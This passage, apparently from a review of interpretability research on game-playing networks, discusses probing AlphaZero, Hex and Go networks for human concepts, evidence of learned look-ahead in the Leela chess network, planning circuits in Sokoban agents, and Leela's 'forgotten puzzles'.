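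In the trained network, probes predicted Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (which compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight) best in the early layers and much less well in the later ones. The simple difference in material became easier to predict with depth, so the later layers still held information about the pieces, but less about Stockfish's particular way of valuing them. During training, AlphaZero's activations first came to match Stockfish's formula for threats more closely, then matched it less as play improved. This slightly supports Olah's guess that concepts become more alien beyond human level, but a strong player would also improve on a formula from 2016 without any alien ideas.

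McGrath and colleagues also examined the worst 0.05% of the probe's predictions of Stockfish's overall score. In 12 of these positions, the probe predicted a score far too favorable to White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, usually in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays exchanges out to the end before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the coming capture into account. In these cases, the network's activations contained information that Stockfish's score left out.

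### The order in which AlphaZero learned

McGrath and colleagues also ran the analysis in the other direction, predicting the value network's output from the concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the implied piece values settled near the textbook ones after 128,000 training steps. Among Stockfish's broader scores, material and space were the first to help predict the output, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps.

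Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, arrived at a similar order by studying games. Before seeing the other results, he looked at 100 games from each of three matches between versions of AlphaZero at different stages of training. The version with 32,000 training steps won every game against the one with 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to the weaker version's crude sense of what pieces are worth. He thought the 64,000-step version mainly understood king safety better, and that the 128,000-step version was better still at judging which attacks would work. His agreement with the other results is reassuring because he used a completely different method, though impressions of playing style can't show what is in the activations.

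Kramnik also suspected that tactical skill came before positional skill. McGrath and colleagues tested this with 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The 64,000-step version outperformed the 32,000-step version by 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. This 22-point difference is in the direction he predicted, but it is small.

AlphaZero's first moves as White became less varied during training, whereas human first moves became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, where $k$ equally likely moves count as $\log_2 k$. The untrained network spread its probability about evenly over all 20 legal moves, which is 4.32 bits. After a million training steps the average was 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Recorded human games from before 1800 come to only 0.33 bits, because almost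 everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares. Top-level human play had reached 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is loose because the human games come from relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes early training and its self-play deliberately adds randomness.

AlphaZero's choice of moves also depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two replies on the third move that modern players consider about equally good. Two training runs gave one of them, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 93% and 89%. The other two runs gave 89% and 86% to the alternative, a pawn move. Someone who studied only one of these networks might have concluded that training had revealed the better move.

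### Building positions around one concept

Many concepts occur together in positions from real games, which makes it hard to know which of them a probe has picked up. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) partly avoided this problem by generating their own positions in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain. They studied an AlphaZero-style program on a 9×9 board and chose nine concepts from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the owner can connect the stones by taking the other.

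Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept. The boards without the concept had similar pieces, but those that would have formed the pattern were scattered at random. As a control, they moved every cell to a new place, using the same rearrangement for all boards, and trained new probes on the network's activations for the scrambled boards. These boards contain the same information as the originals but mean nothing in Hex. The researchers subtracted the probes' accuracy on scrambled boards from their accuracy on real ones and called the difference selectivity. If a probe scored 90% on real boards and 70% on scrambled ones, for example, only 20 points would reflect anything specific to Hex. Selectivity was high for concepts that could win the game at once and slightly lower for those that would matter only later.

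They also checked whether the program could use the concepts. In each test the opponent attacks a pattern, and the program loses unless it finds the right reply. By the end of training it could use all seven concepts that help a player connect. The other two concern cells that a player should leave alone because filling them cannot change the result, and the program still wasted moves in 25% of those tests. Training rewards the program for winning, however long that takes, so it does little to teach the program that a move is pointless once the game is decided. A much stronger player may not need every concept that people consider important.

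Performance on these tests improved before the probes did, and the full program passed them using search before the policy network could pass them alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later. This is what one would expect from self-play. They did not test whether the activations their probes relied on caused the good moves.

Many Go concepts have no satisfactory written rule, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used written comments as labels in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They collected 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players, and trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain a given Go term. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above a random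 position whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

They compared a network that had learned by imitating 228,000 games with ELF OpenGo, which had learned by self-play:

| Term in the comment | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari (a threat to capture) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
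| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Force | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The labels cause much of the weakness in the lower rows. Reviewers often don't mention an eye that both players can see, and "force" has everyday meanings as well as its Go meaning. When Tomlin and colleagues replaced the comment-based labels with programmed rules for four patterns, including eyes and walls, the averages rose to 0.96 and 0.98. The programmed patterns were easiest to read from the early layers, while the words from the comments were easiest to read from the later layers.

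Across all the words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so Go vocabulary was about as readable in the network that had taught itself as in the one that had learned by imitation. Part of this agreement must come from the words themselves, since some are easier to predict from the board whichever network is used. Go terms were generally more predictable than ordinary control words, but the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, better than most of the Go terms. That word presumably appears in comments on particular kinds of position, which would let it score well without the networks having a special concept of opponents. A Go term could score well for the same reason.

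### From readable to used

A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the concept. The probe may have found something else that usually accompanies the concept in the test positions, or information that the layers carry forward but don't use. Baselines and control tasks can rule out the possibility that the probe is computing the concept itself, but they can't show that the rest of the network relies on what the probe found.

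To show that, researchers have to change something and observe the effect. Suppose $w$ is the probe's list of weights for "my queen is under attack". They can remove that direction from the activations $z$ by computing

$$z' = z-\frac{w\cdot z}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

and let the remaining layers continue from $z'$. Since $w\cdot z'=0$, the probe now gives the same answer for every position. If the policy network stops moving attacked queens to safety but otherwise plays as before, it was probably using that direction. If nothing changes, the probe may have found a bystander.

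A version of this called amnesic probing repeats the removal until linear probes can no longer find the concept. But later layers can sometimes recover the concept from what remains, and the removal can damage other information that the network needs. McGrath and colleagues add that altered activations may be unlike anything the network normally produces, in which case its output may be nonsense. Changing the board position instead is no easier, because chess concepts are entangled. For instance, moving a pinned queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

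Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, found a more expensive way to measure whether a concept matters. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network of its own. They trained this network once on the full data and six more times, each time leaving out every position that showed a certain concept. Each of the six then played 9,000 games against the normal version:

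| Positions missing from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers designed the last concept to be useless, and its effect is within the margin of error. Probes were most accurate for the queen and least accurate for the dark-square pawns, as one would hope. But they were almost equally accurate for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although the bishop pair mattered about twice as much.

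For the less important concepts, probes were also about as accurate on the network that had never trained on an example as on the normal one, so much of what they read must have been available without any specific learning. The drop in accuracy between the two networks, measured with a small neural network as the probe, correlated at 0.92 with the loss in Elo, compared with 0.69 for the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe. Six concepts are too few to put much weight on either figure, and removing positions from training may also have removed other useful lessons. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, which is the usual control and takes much less compute, didn't help.

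### Do the deeper layers hold alien concepts?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different type of network, an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed it for six strategic concepts, using test positions that experts had sorted by themes such as the knight outpost, a protected square deep in enemy territory. Their best method recognised concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15, where guessing would score 50%. They conclude that the deeper layers, which determine the move, drift towards representations alien to humans.

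Their second experiment used Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start so that memorised openings are useless. The transformer plays it far worse than ordinary chess. Players rated above 2,200 labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the best of three probing methods:

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
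|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall from the first column to the second as 10 to 20% and attribute it to memorised patterns. Their full results, covering all three methods, show falls of between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points. A fall of that size could easily come from training the probe on one kind of position and testing it on another. The last column is also evidence against their explanation. If the network represented the concepts differently in Chess960, probes trained there should have done clearly better than probes trained on standard chess. The Chess960 probes did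 worse on three concepts and at most two points better on the others, though they had few positions to learn from.

The fall in the deeper layers is larger, but it too can be explained without alien concepts. A network that has used the knight outpost to narrow down its move doesn't have to keep the outpost in readable form. The information may also still be there in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated this with a network that compresses a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuilds the position from those numbers alone. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt board showed the answer almost perfectly.

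Lomasov and colleagues also tried a small neural network as a probe, and its accuracy fell with depth too. But even on standard chess it was only 57 to 67% accurate, worse than the linear methods. It had access to all the information they used and could in principle have matched them, so it probably had too little training data. The other two methods used only the activations from which the network computes its move, so they would have missed a concept stored elsewhere in the same layer. The researchers also report no baseline from the raw board or an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 85% accuracy in the early layers comes from what the network learned.

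Other networks don't show the same decline. Most of AlphaZero's scores levelled off with depth, the Go terms were most readable in later layers, and in Hex the final layers were best for concepts that could win immediately. Depth is also a poor proxy for strength, because all the layers belong to the same player. Comparing weaker and stronger versions of one network, as McGrath and colleagues did, is a better test of whether a network's concepts become less human as it improves. In their comparison, most human concepts became more readable with training. There is good evidence that linear probes for six concepts work poorly in the transformer's deeper layers, but this is fairly weak evidence about what those layers contain.

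### What human labels leave out

Every probe in these studies began with a label that came from a person or from a rule that a person wrote. A concept with such a label is already part of human knowledge, so a successful probe can only add to $M \cap H$. Probing for more human concepts would not reveal one in $M - H$. The 12 positions with a queen to be taken came closest, because the activations disagreed with the label for a reason, but any player would recognise that reason.

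McGrath and colleagues found that most of their concepts became no easier to read from the activations after about the middle of the network. They suggest that the later layers are used to choose the move or to compute features that were not on their list. To look for such features without labels, they used non-negative matrix factorisation. AlphaZero has 256 activations per square at each layer. For each layer, the technique finds 36 patterns, or factors, that can be added in different amounts to approximate the activations of any square. Across 20 layers, this gave 720 factors.

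The researchers could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. Some may represent ideas that players have no name for, which is why Schut and colleagues later searched for concept vectors without human labels. Others may be artefacts, since choosing the wrong number of factors can blend familiar concepts into something unrecognisable. Several of the factors they could explain related to possible moves. Some tracked where each side's pieces could move diagonally, and one in layer 3 counted the opponent's pieces that could reach each square. Another seemed to mark the current player's possible moves, with higher values for better ones.

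## Evidence that chess networks compute future moves

A player who gives up a knight usually has a later move in mind and can explain the sacrifice by naming that move. Whether researchers could get a similar explanation from a chess network depends on how the network chooses its moves. If it works out some future moves in a single pass through its layers, its activations contain a plan that researchers could try to read. The network might instead combine a huge number of rules of thumb, such as "a knight check next to a cornered king is often strong", in which case there would be no plan to find and an accurate explanation of the sacrifice would be a long list of patterns and weights.

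Through self-play, a policy network might learn to match the results of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) either by carrying out something like a search itself or by learning the usual results of searches in similar positions. Look-ahead here means computation inside the network that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, without outside search.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that chess networks compute future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off MCTS and studied the 15-layer Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues later used. A slightly smaller Leela network, using only its policy output, has reached Lichess ratings above 2,600, far above most amateurs but clearly below the best players.

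### One token per square

This version of Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a separate list of activations for each token. Leela keeps a separate list for each of the 64 squares of the board.

Squares exchange information through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much each square's activations draw on those of every other square. After the last layer, the score for a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target square).

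If the network ends up storing its present move on that move's squares, it might store future moves in the same way. Before testing this idea, Jenner and colleagues retrained Leela slightly to work from the current position alone, instead of the current position and the previous seven, and it played as well as before.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the third move of a solution is the solver's second. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a solution at least three moves long. To find the ones that probably required look-ahead, they used a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters against the full network's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

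- The small network gave every one of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less.
- The full network gave every one of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%, which means that the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original collection.

In one position, White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king on h8. Black has to capture the knight with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The target square of the first move is g6, and that of the third is h4. When the network chooses its first move, h4 is still empty and the h-file is still closed.

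### Swapping activations between two positions

The first test was activation patching, which replaces some of the network's activations with those from a slightly different position. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred altered positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. To find a change that ruins the solution in a way the small network does not detect, they kept only changes that lowered the full network's probability for the original move below 10% while barely affecting the small network's. Of these, they picked the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king, so a piece there would block the rook's check.

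The test then has three steps:

1. Run the network on the altered position and record its activations.
2. Run it on the original position, but at one layer replace the activations of a single square with the recorded ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how far the correct move has fallen.

The measure is the drop in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. A drop of 1.88 lowers $p$ from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%.

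In the knight puzzle, the most sensitive square in the early layers is necessarily h6, because the two positions differ there. In the late layers it is g6, as expected, because the score for the knight move depends on that square. But in the middle layers it is h4, an empty square that matters only because the rook will land there two moves later. Information about whether the combination works seems to travel from h6 to g6 through h4.

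The pattern holds across the whole collection. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. As a demanding baseline, Jenner and colleagues took the most sensitive square in each puzzle from the 61 that were neither altered nor the target of the first or third move. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. In a later version of the paper, they found a similar pattern when they measured the value network's estimate of the chance of winning.

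The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it landed on a square of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best defence doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Cutting a single link

If h4 holds information that the network uses at g6, some part of the network must carry it there. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, and the 12th head in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, that weight carries information from h4 to g6.

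They then ablated this one weight by setting it to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. This is a remarkably large effect for one weight, since the whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights. In most puzzles, though, the drop was smaller than 1.5, so the network must have other routes for the information or other ways of solving the puzzle.

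Jenner and colleagues ran a related test on what happens after the third move. They found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a piece moves (22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks). If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could be computing what the rook will attack from its new square. In the heads matching the piece that moved, they cut every link out of its new square except the one back to where it came from. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, which excludes the knight puzzle. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in heads for other pieces, or links from a random square, made little difference.

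### Reading the move two turns ahead

The last test was a probe. A linear probe reads one list of activations, but the attention result suggested that the information lies in the relation between two squares. Jenner and colleagues therefore used a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of squares. Given the first move's target $t_1$, it assigns every square $y$ a probability of being the third move's target $t_3$:

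$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1}\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of 768 activations at square $y$, and the probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$, which each compress 768 activations into 32 numbers. The probe multiplies the two compressed lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. (The original formula also adds a constant, which cancels out.) In the knight puzzle, the probe compares g6 with every square on the board and succeeds if h4 scores highest. If h4 scored 6 and every other square 0, for example, h4 would get a probability of 86%. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece will come from.

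After training on 70% of the puzzles, the probe used activations from layer 12 to find the third move's target square in 92% of the rest. On a copy of Leela with random weights, it found the square in 15%. The probe's two matrices contain about 49,000 numbers, so it is tiny even compared with the small network. That network gave the third move a probability of 10% or less when shown the board after the first two moves. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles to defeat the small network and never trained it on them. But the probe is unlikely to have worked out the answer by itself.

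The 92% accuracy was measured on puzzles that Leela solves and where the reply is nearly forced. It would almost certainly be lower in ordinary positions, where several continuations are reasonable and there may be no single third move to predict.

### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth. He sorted puzzles by which moves share a target square. The knight sacrifice is type 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. In type 123, all three moves land on different squares.

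Patching the fifth move's target square had some effect in most types of five-move puzzle, strongest in type 11223 and barely visible in type 11233. For the seventh move, patching had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead. The evidence is strong for the third move, reasonable for the fifth, and weak for the seventh.

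Cruz found that the head Jenner and colleagues singled out matters most in type 112 puzzles and when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer plays a larger role in some longer lines without checkmate, and no single head stands out in types 122 and 123. However, the first head seems to respond to the same pattern at different distances. When two consecutive moves land on one square and the next lands on another, it tends to carry information back from the later square, whether the three moves are moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. A few types of puzzle don't fit this rule. Even so, the reuse of one mechanism at several depths fits a look-ahead procedure better than separately memorised combinations.

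Cruz also trained probes that identify the opponent's moves with high accuracy. The activations therefore contain information about the opponent's replies, but patching gives no evidence that the network uses it directly.

### Look-ahead and search

A network could look ahead without searching. For example, it might compute one promising line and, if that line fails, default to a safe move by rule of thumb. Search means working out at least two lines and choosing between them by their outcomes, as MCTS does when it rejects its first choice because the replies are too strong. Jenner and colleagues tested only positions with one clearly best line, and they do not claim that Leela searches.

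Cruz looked for positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. He also required a high-probability continuation after each move, no checkmate, and separate target squares for the two lines, A and B. Only around 600 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified. When Cruz patched the target square of B's third move, the probability of A's first move often rose. Patching the target square of A's third move likewise often raised the probability of B's first move.

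Search would produce this result, and look-ahead along one line can't fully explain it. But the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so anything that makes B look worse will tend to raise A's probability. The result suggests that Leela works out both lines and that both affect its choice. It doesn't show that the network compares them anywhere before the final step, and the important head seemed to handle the two lines independently. The effects were also small, and the groups of puzzles in his detailed results contained 36 to 111 examples. In at least half of the positions, Leela already noticeably preferred one of the moves.

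### Does the choice of puzzles create the effect?

Jenner and colleagues kept only the one in 40 puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead, so a sceptic could argue that this selection guaranteed they would find it. They had started with ordinary tactical puzzles, where the effects were noisier and often small.

However, the filters can't explain the main result. They use only the networks' outputs, not their activations, and they don't favour puzzles in which h4 matters more than the other squares. The main comparison is also between squares within the same puzzle, so harder puzzles alone would not produce the result.

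Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though one of its intermediate layers has the solution. They found the same patterns, with a probe accuracy of 79% compared with 90% on solved puzzles, so selecting only puzzles that Leela solves doesn't explain the original result. But these puzzles had passed the same difficulty filters, and 87% of them involved a sacrifice, so they don't show whether the result holds in quieter positions.

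The choice of puzzles limits what the results cover. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. In the other 17% of filtered puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and cutting the link between the two target squares had less effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their evidence comes from sharp tactical positions, above all sacrifices, and doesn't establish that the same mechanism produces the quiet moves that make up most of a game.

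A more serious objection is that the altered positions may not distinguish lookahead from pattern recognition. Jenner and colleagues chose each one so that Leela would reject the original move, usually because a later part of the combination no longer works. Any network that does this must have information about the later part, however it got that information. Suppose Leela had learned a single complicated pattern in which a knight sacrifice on g6 is good if the king is on h8 and can't escape, the h-pawn has to capture, a rook can reach the h-file, and nothing can get in the way. It would still need the information about h4, so patching that square could ruin its answer, and a probe might well find the rook's destination.

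A network that follows the moves should be able to find a combination of familiar parts even if it has never seen them together, while a network with a stock of long patterns should fail. Leela is probably somewhere in between, where a network might, for example, have a pattern that works for any rook on any file. Its heads that follow piece moves all over the board suggest fairly general mechanisms. However, Cruz built positions by hand in which two different first moves each force checkmate on the next turn, a situation he could not find in the Lichess collection. Leela did not always choose either move, even in relatively simple cases. He concedes that his experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

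One way to distinguish lookahead from memorisation would be to remove all examples of one checkmate pattern from the value network's training data but keep them in the policy network's. A network that looks ahead could still predict the win by following its own moves to the end and recognising the final position, but one that had only memorised winning positions could not.

The distinction matters less for elicitation if the aim is only to learn which future move Leela's choice relies on, because the probe can supply that move in either case, at least in puzzles of this kind. It matters more if the aim is to learn why the move works, because a person can check a chain of moves on a board.

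### A shortcut in Go

At least one Go network predicts the outcome of a long sequence of moves without any sign of following the moves. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studies how Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, evaluates ladders. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly threatens to capture some stones and the defender extends them, making a zigzag across the board until the stones reach the edge and are captured. If another of the defender's stones already lies in the path, it breaks the ladder and the threatened stones escape. Beginners learn to read a ladder by imagining the zigzag one move at a time.

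Du made 50 pairs of positions, with and without such a stone, and measured the policy network's probability for the move that continues the ladder. The geometric mean of this probability was 39.7% without the stone and 3.4% with it. Leela Zero's activations form 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. Patching a single channel in the first five blocks of layers produced 79.9% of the difference, while patching the next most important channel produced 15.7%.

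That channel seems to detect a stone in a certain direction. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel's activations hardly changed. Each of the four directions in which a ladder can run has its own channel. Leela Zero was also much worse at judging ladders that were already unusually long or short at the start. Du attributes the difficulty with long ladders to their rarity in training. A general procedure for following the zigzag would be less likely to have this weakness. Du had less success in tracing how the channel gets its information, so that process could still include some step-by-step computation. The network has little opportunity for it, though, because information can travel only two points per block and the judgement is ready about as soon as information about the distant stone can arrive.

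An analyst who used that channel to explain this network's move would correctly learn that a stone is in the way, but would not find a sequence of moves.

### Plans in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of planning inside a game-playing network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned by trial and error, with no built-in simulator of the game. They require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

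Researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which a box-pushing agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the board. When the predictions from the activations were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. Changing the relevant activations changed what the agent did.

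Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design builds a plan. Of its 96 channels, 59 store future movements and are called path channels. High activation at a square in one of the "right" channels, for example, means that a box there will move right. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did this to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels, so the number of channels explains only part of the difference.

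The network's weights extend each path one square at a time and tend to continue it straight unless something is in the way. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace them. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to enable it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. They also found similar channels and weights in four other networks that had trained separately.

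Jenner and colleagues have no comparable account of how Leela builds its lines, and one would be much harder to find in chess. Sokoban has no opponent, and its plans are paths that can be drawn on the board. The Sokoban network also runs the same three layers three times for every move and carries its plan over to the next move, so it can repeatedly apply a rule that extends a path by one square. Leela has to do all its look-ahead in 15 layers that each run once, which may be one reason the evidence fades by the seventh move.

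## Correct answers left unplayed, and gaps behind superhuman play

Sandmann and colleagues showed that when Leela fails a puzzle, a layer partway through its network has often favoured the winning move. They found this in thousands of puzzles. Conversely, strong play can hide gaps in an engine's knowledge. KataGo is far stronger than any person, yet it misjudges one kind of position so badly that amateurs can learn to beat it.

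### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique first used on language models. The part of Leela that produces move probabilities normally receives the last layer's activations. The logit lens gives it an earlier layer's activations instead, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. This can work because each layer adds its results to a running total, so the activations keep roughly the same format throughout.

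Leela needed an adapted version of the lens because Leela rescales the running total after every step, and activations taken from the middle have not gone through the later rescalings. Sandmann and colleagues kept those rescalings but set everything the later layers would have added to zero. Their lens has no trained parts, whereas some other versions learn to predict the final output from each layer, which would tend to hide the disagreements Sandmann and colleagues were looking for.

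They then held a tournament between the readings from the input and from the 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14), with 400 games for each pair. The table shows some of the resulting ratings, next to the move probabilities in one puzzle where Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen.

| Reading from | Elo rating | Queen takes f1 (mates) | Queen takes h2 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
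| Input | 351 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final) | 2,268 | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The ratings rise with depth, and more than half of the gain comes after layer 11. This is good evidence that the readings are meaningful, since noise would not produce steadily stronger players.

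In the puzzle, Leela ends up favouring the retreat to c8, after which Stockfish rates Black as almost five pawns worse off. The early layers favour the correct capture, but this is weak evidence that they have found the solution, because they favour captures in general, including the one on h2, which is a terrible blunder. Layer 12 provides stronger evidence because it clearly separates the two captures. The last two layers then stop favouring the correct one.

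### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call these positions forgotten puzzles. The 8,648 puzzles on which they repeated the look-ahead tests are all forgotten puzzles, and Leela solved another 23,601 that passed the same difficulty filters. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required that Leela give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the first move had been played for it. This excludes many cases where a layer picked the right move but the network could not follow it up.

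Sacrifices appear in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, probably partly because the set was filtered for difficulty. In an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, which gives a fairer comparison, they appear in 57% of forgotten puzzles and 26% of solved ones. In the filtered set, the correct move is a check in 76.9% of cases and a capture in 77.9%. Leela plays a quiet move instead 68.3% of the time, even though nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

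In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value network gives a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. The two outputs are compatible because the value network evaluates positions in which the move has already been played. Its average estimate of the winning chance is 21.6% in the puzzle position and 75.6% after the correct move. In the example above, the estimate rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

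A failure of look-ahead can't explain the mistakes, because the repeated tests showed it working much as usual. Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether look-ahead produces the answer that Leela later discards. They used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. In these, they cut the same attention link as in the earlier tests, between the target squares of the third and first moves. The correct move then no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the strongest other link in the same attention head. Cutting the matching link in a second head as well raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%.

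These figures are minimums because the information can take other routes. They show that look-ahead produced many of the discarded answers. In the remaining puzzles, a rule of thumb such as "check the king" may have been enough.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step and drops from first place only in the final step, which processes each square separately.

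### Steering against safe play

Since Leela mostly replaced violent moves with quiet ones, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safety. To measure this, they took Stockfish 8's scores for concepts such as king safety and threats, and computed for each layer $\ell$

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m)-c(s)\big)$$

where $c(s)$ is the concept's score in the current position, $c(s_m)$ is its score after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of that move according to the layer's reading. Suppose one move improves the player's king safety by 20 points and another worsens it by 40. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of +2, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a preference of +14. In a sample of ordinary positions, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and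 reduce the opponent's threats. They put less weight on attacking.

To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, the researchers changed it. They calculated the direction in activation space that most increases a given preference, then pushed the activations along or against it while Leela solved puzzles. The best setting reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13. It raised the share of puzzles solved in the unfiltered set from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

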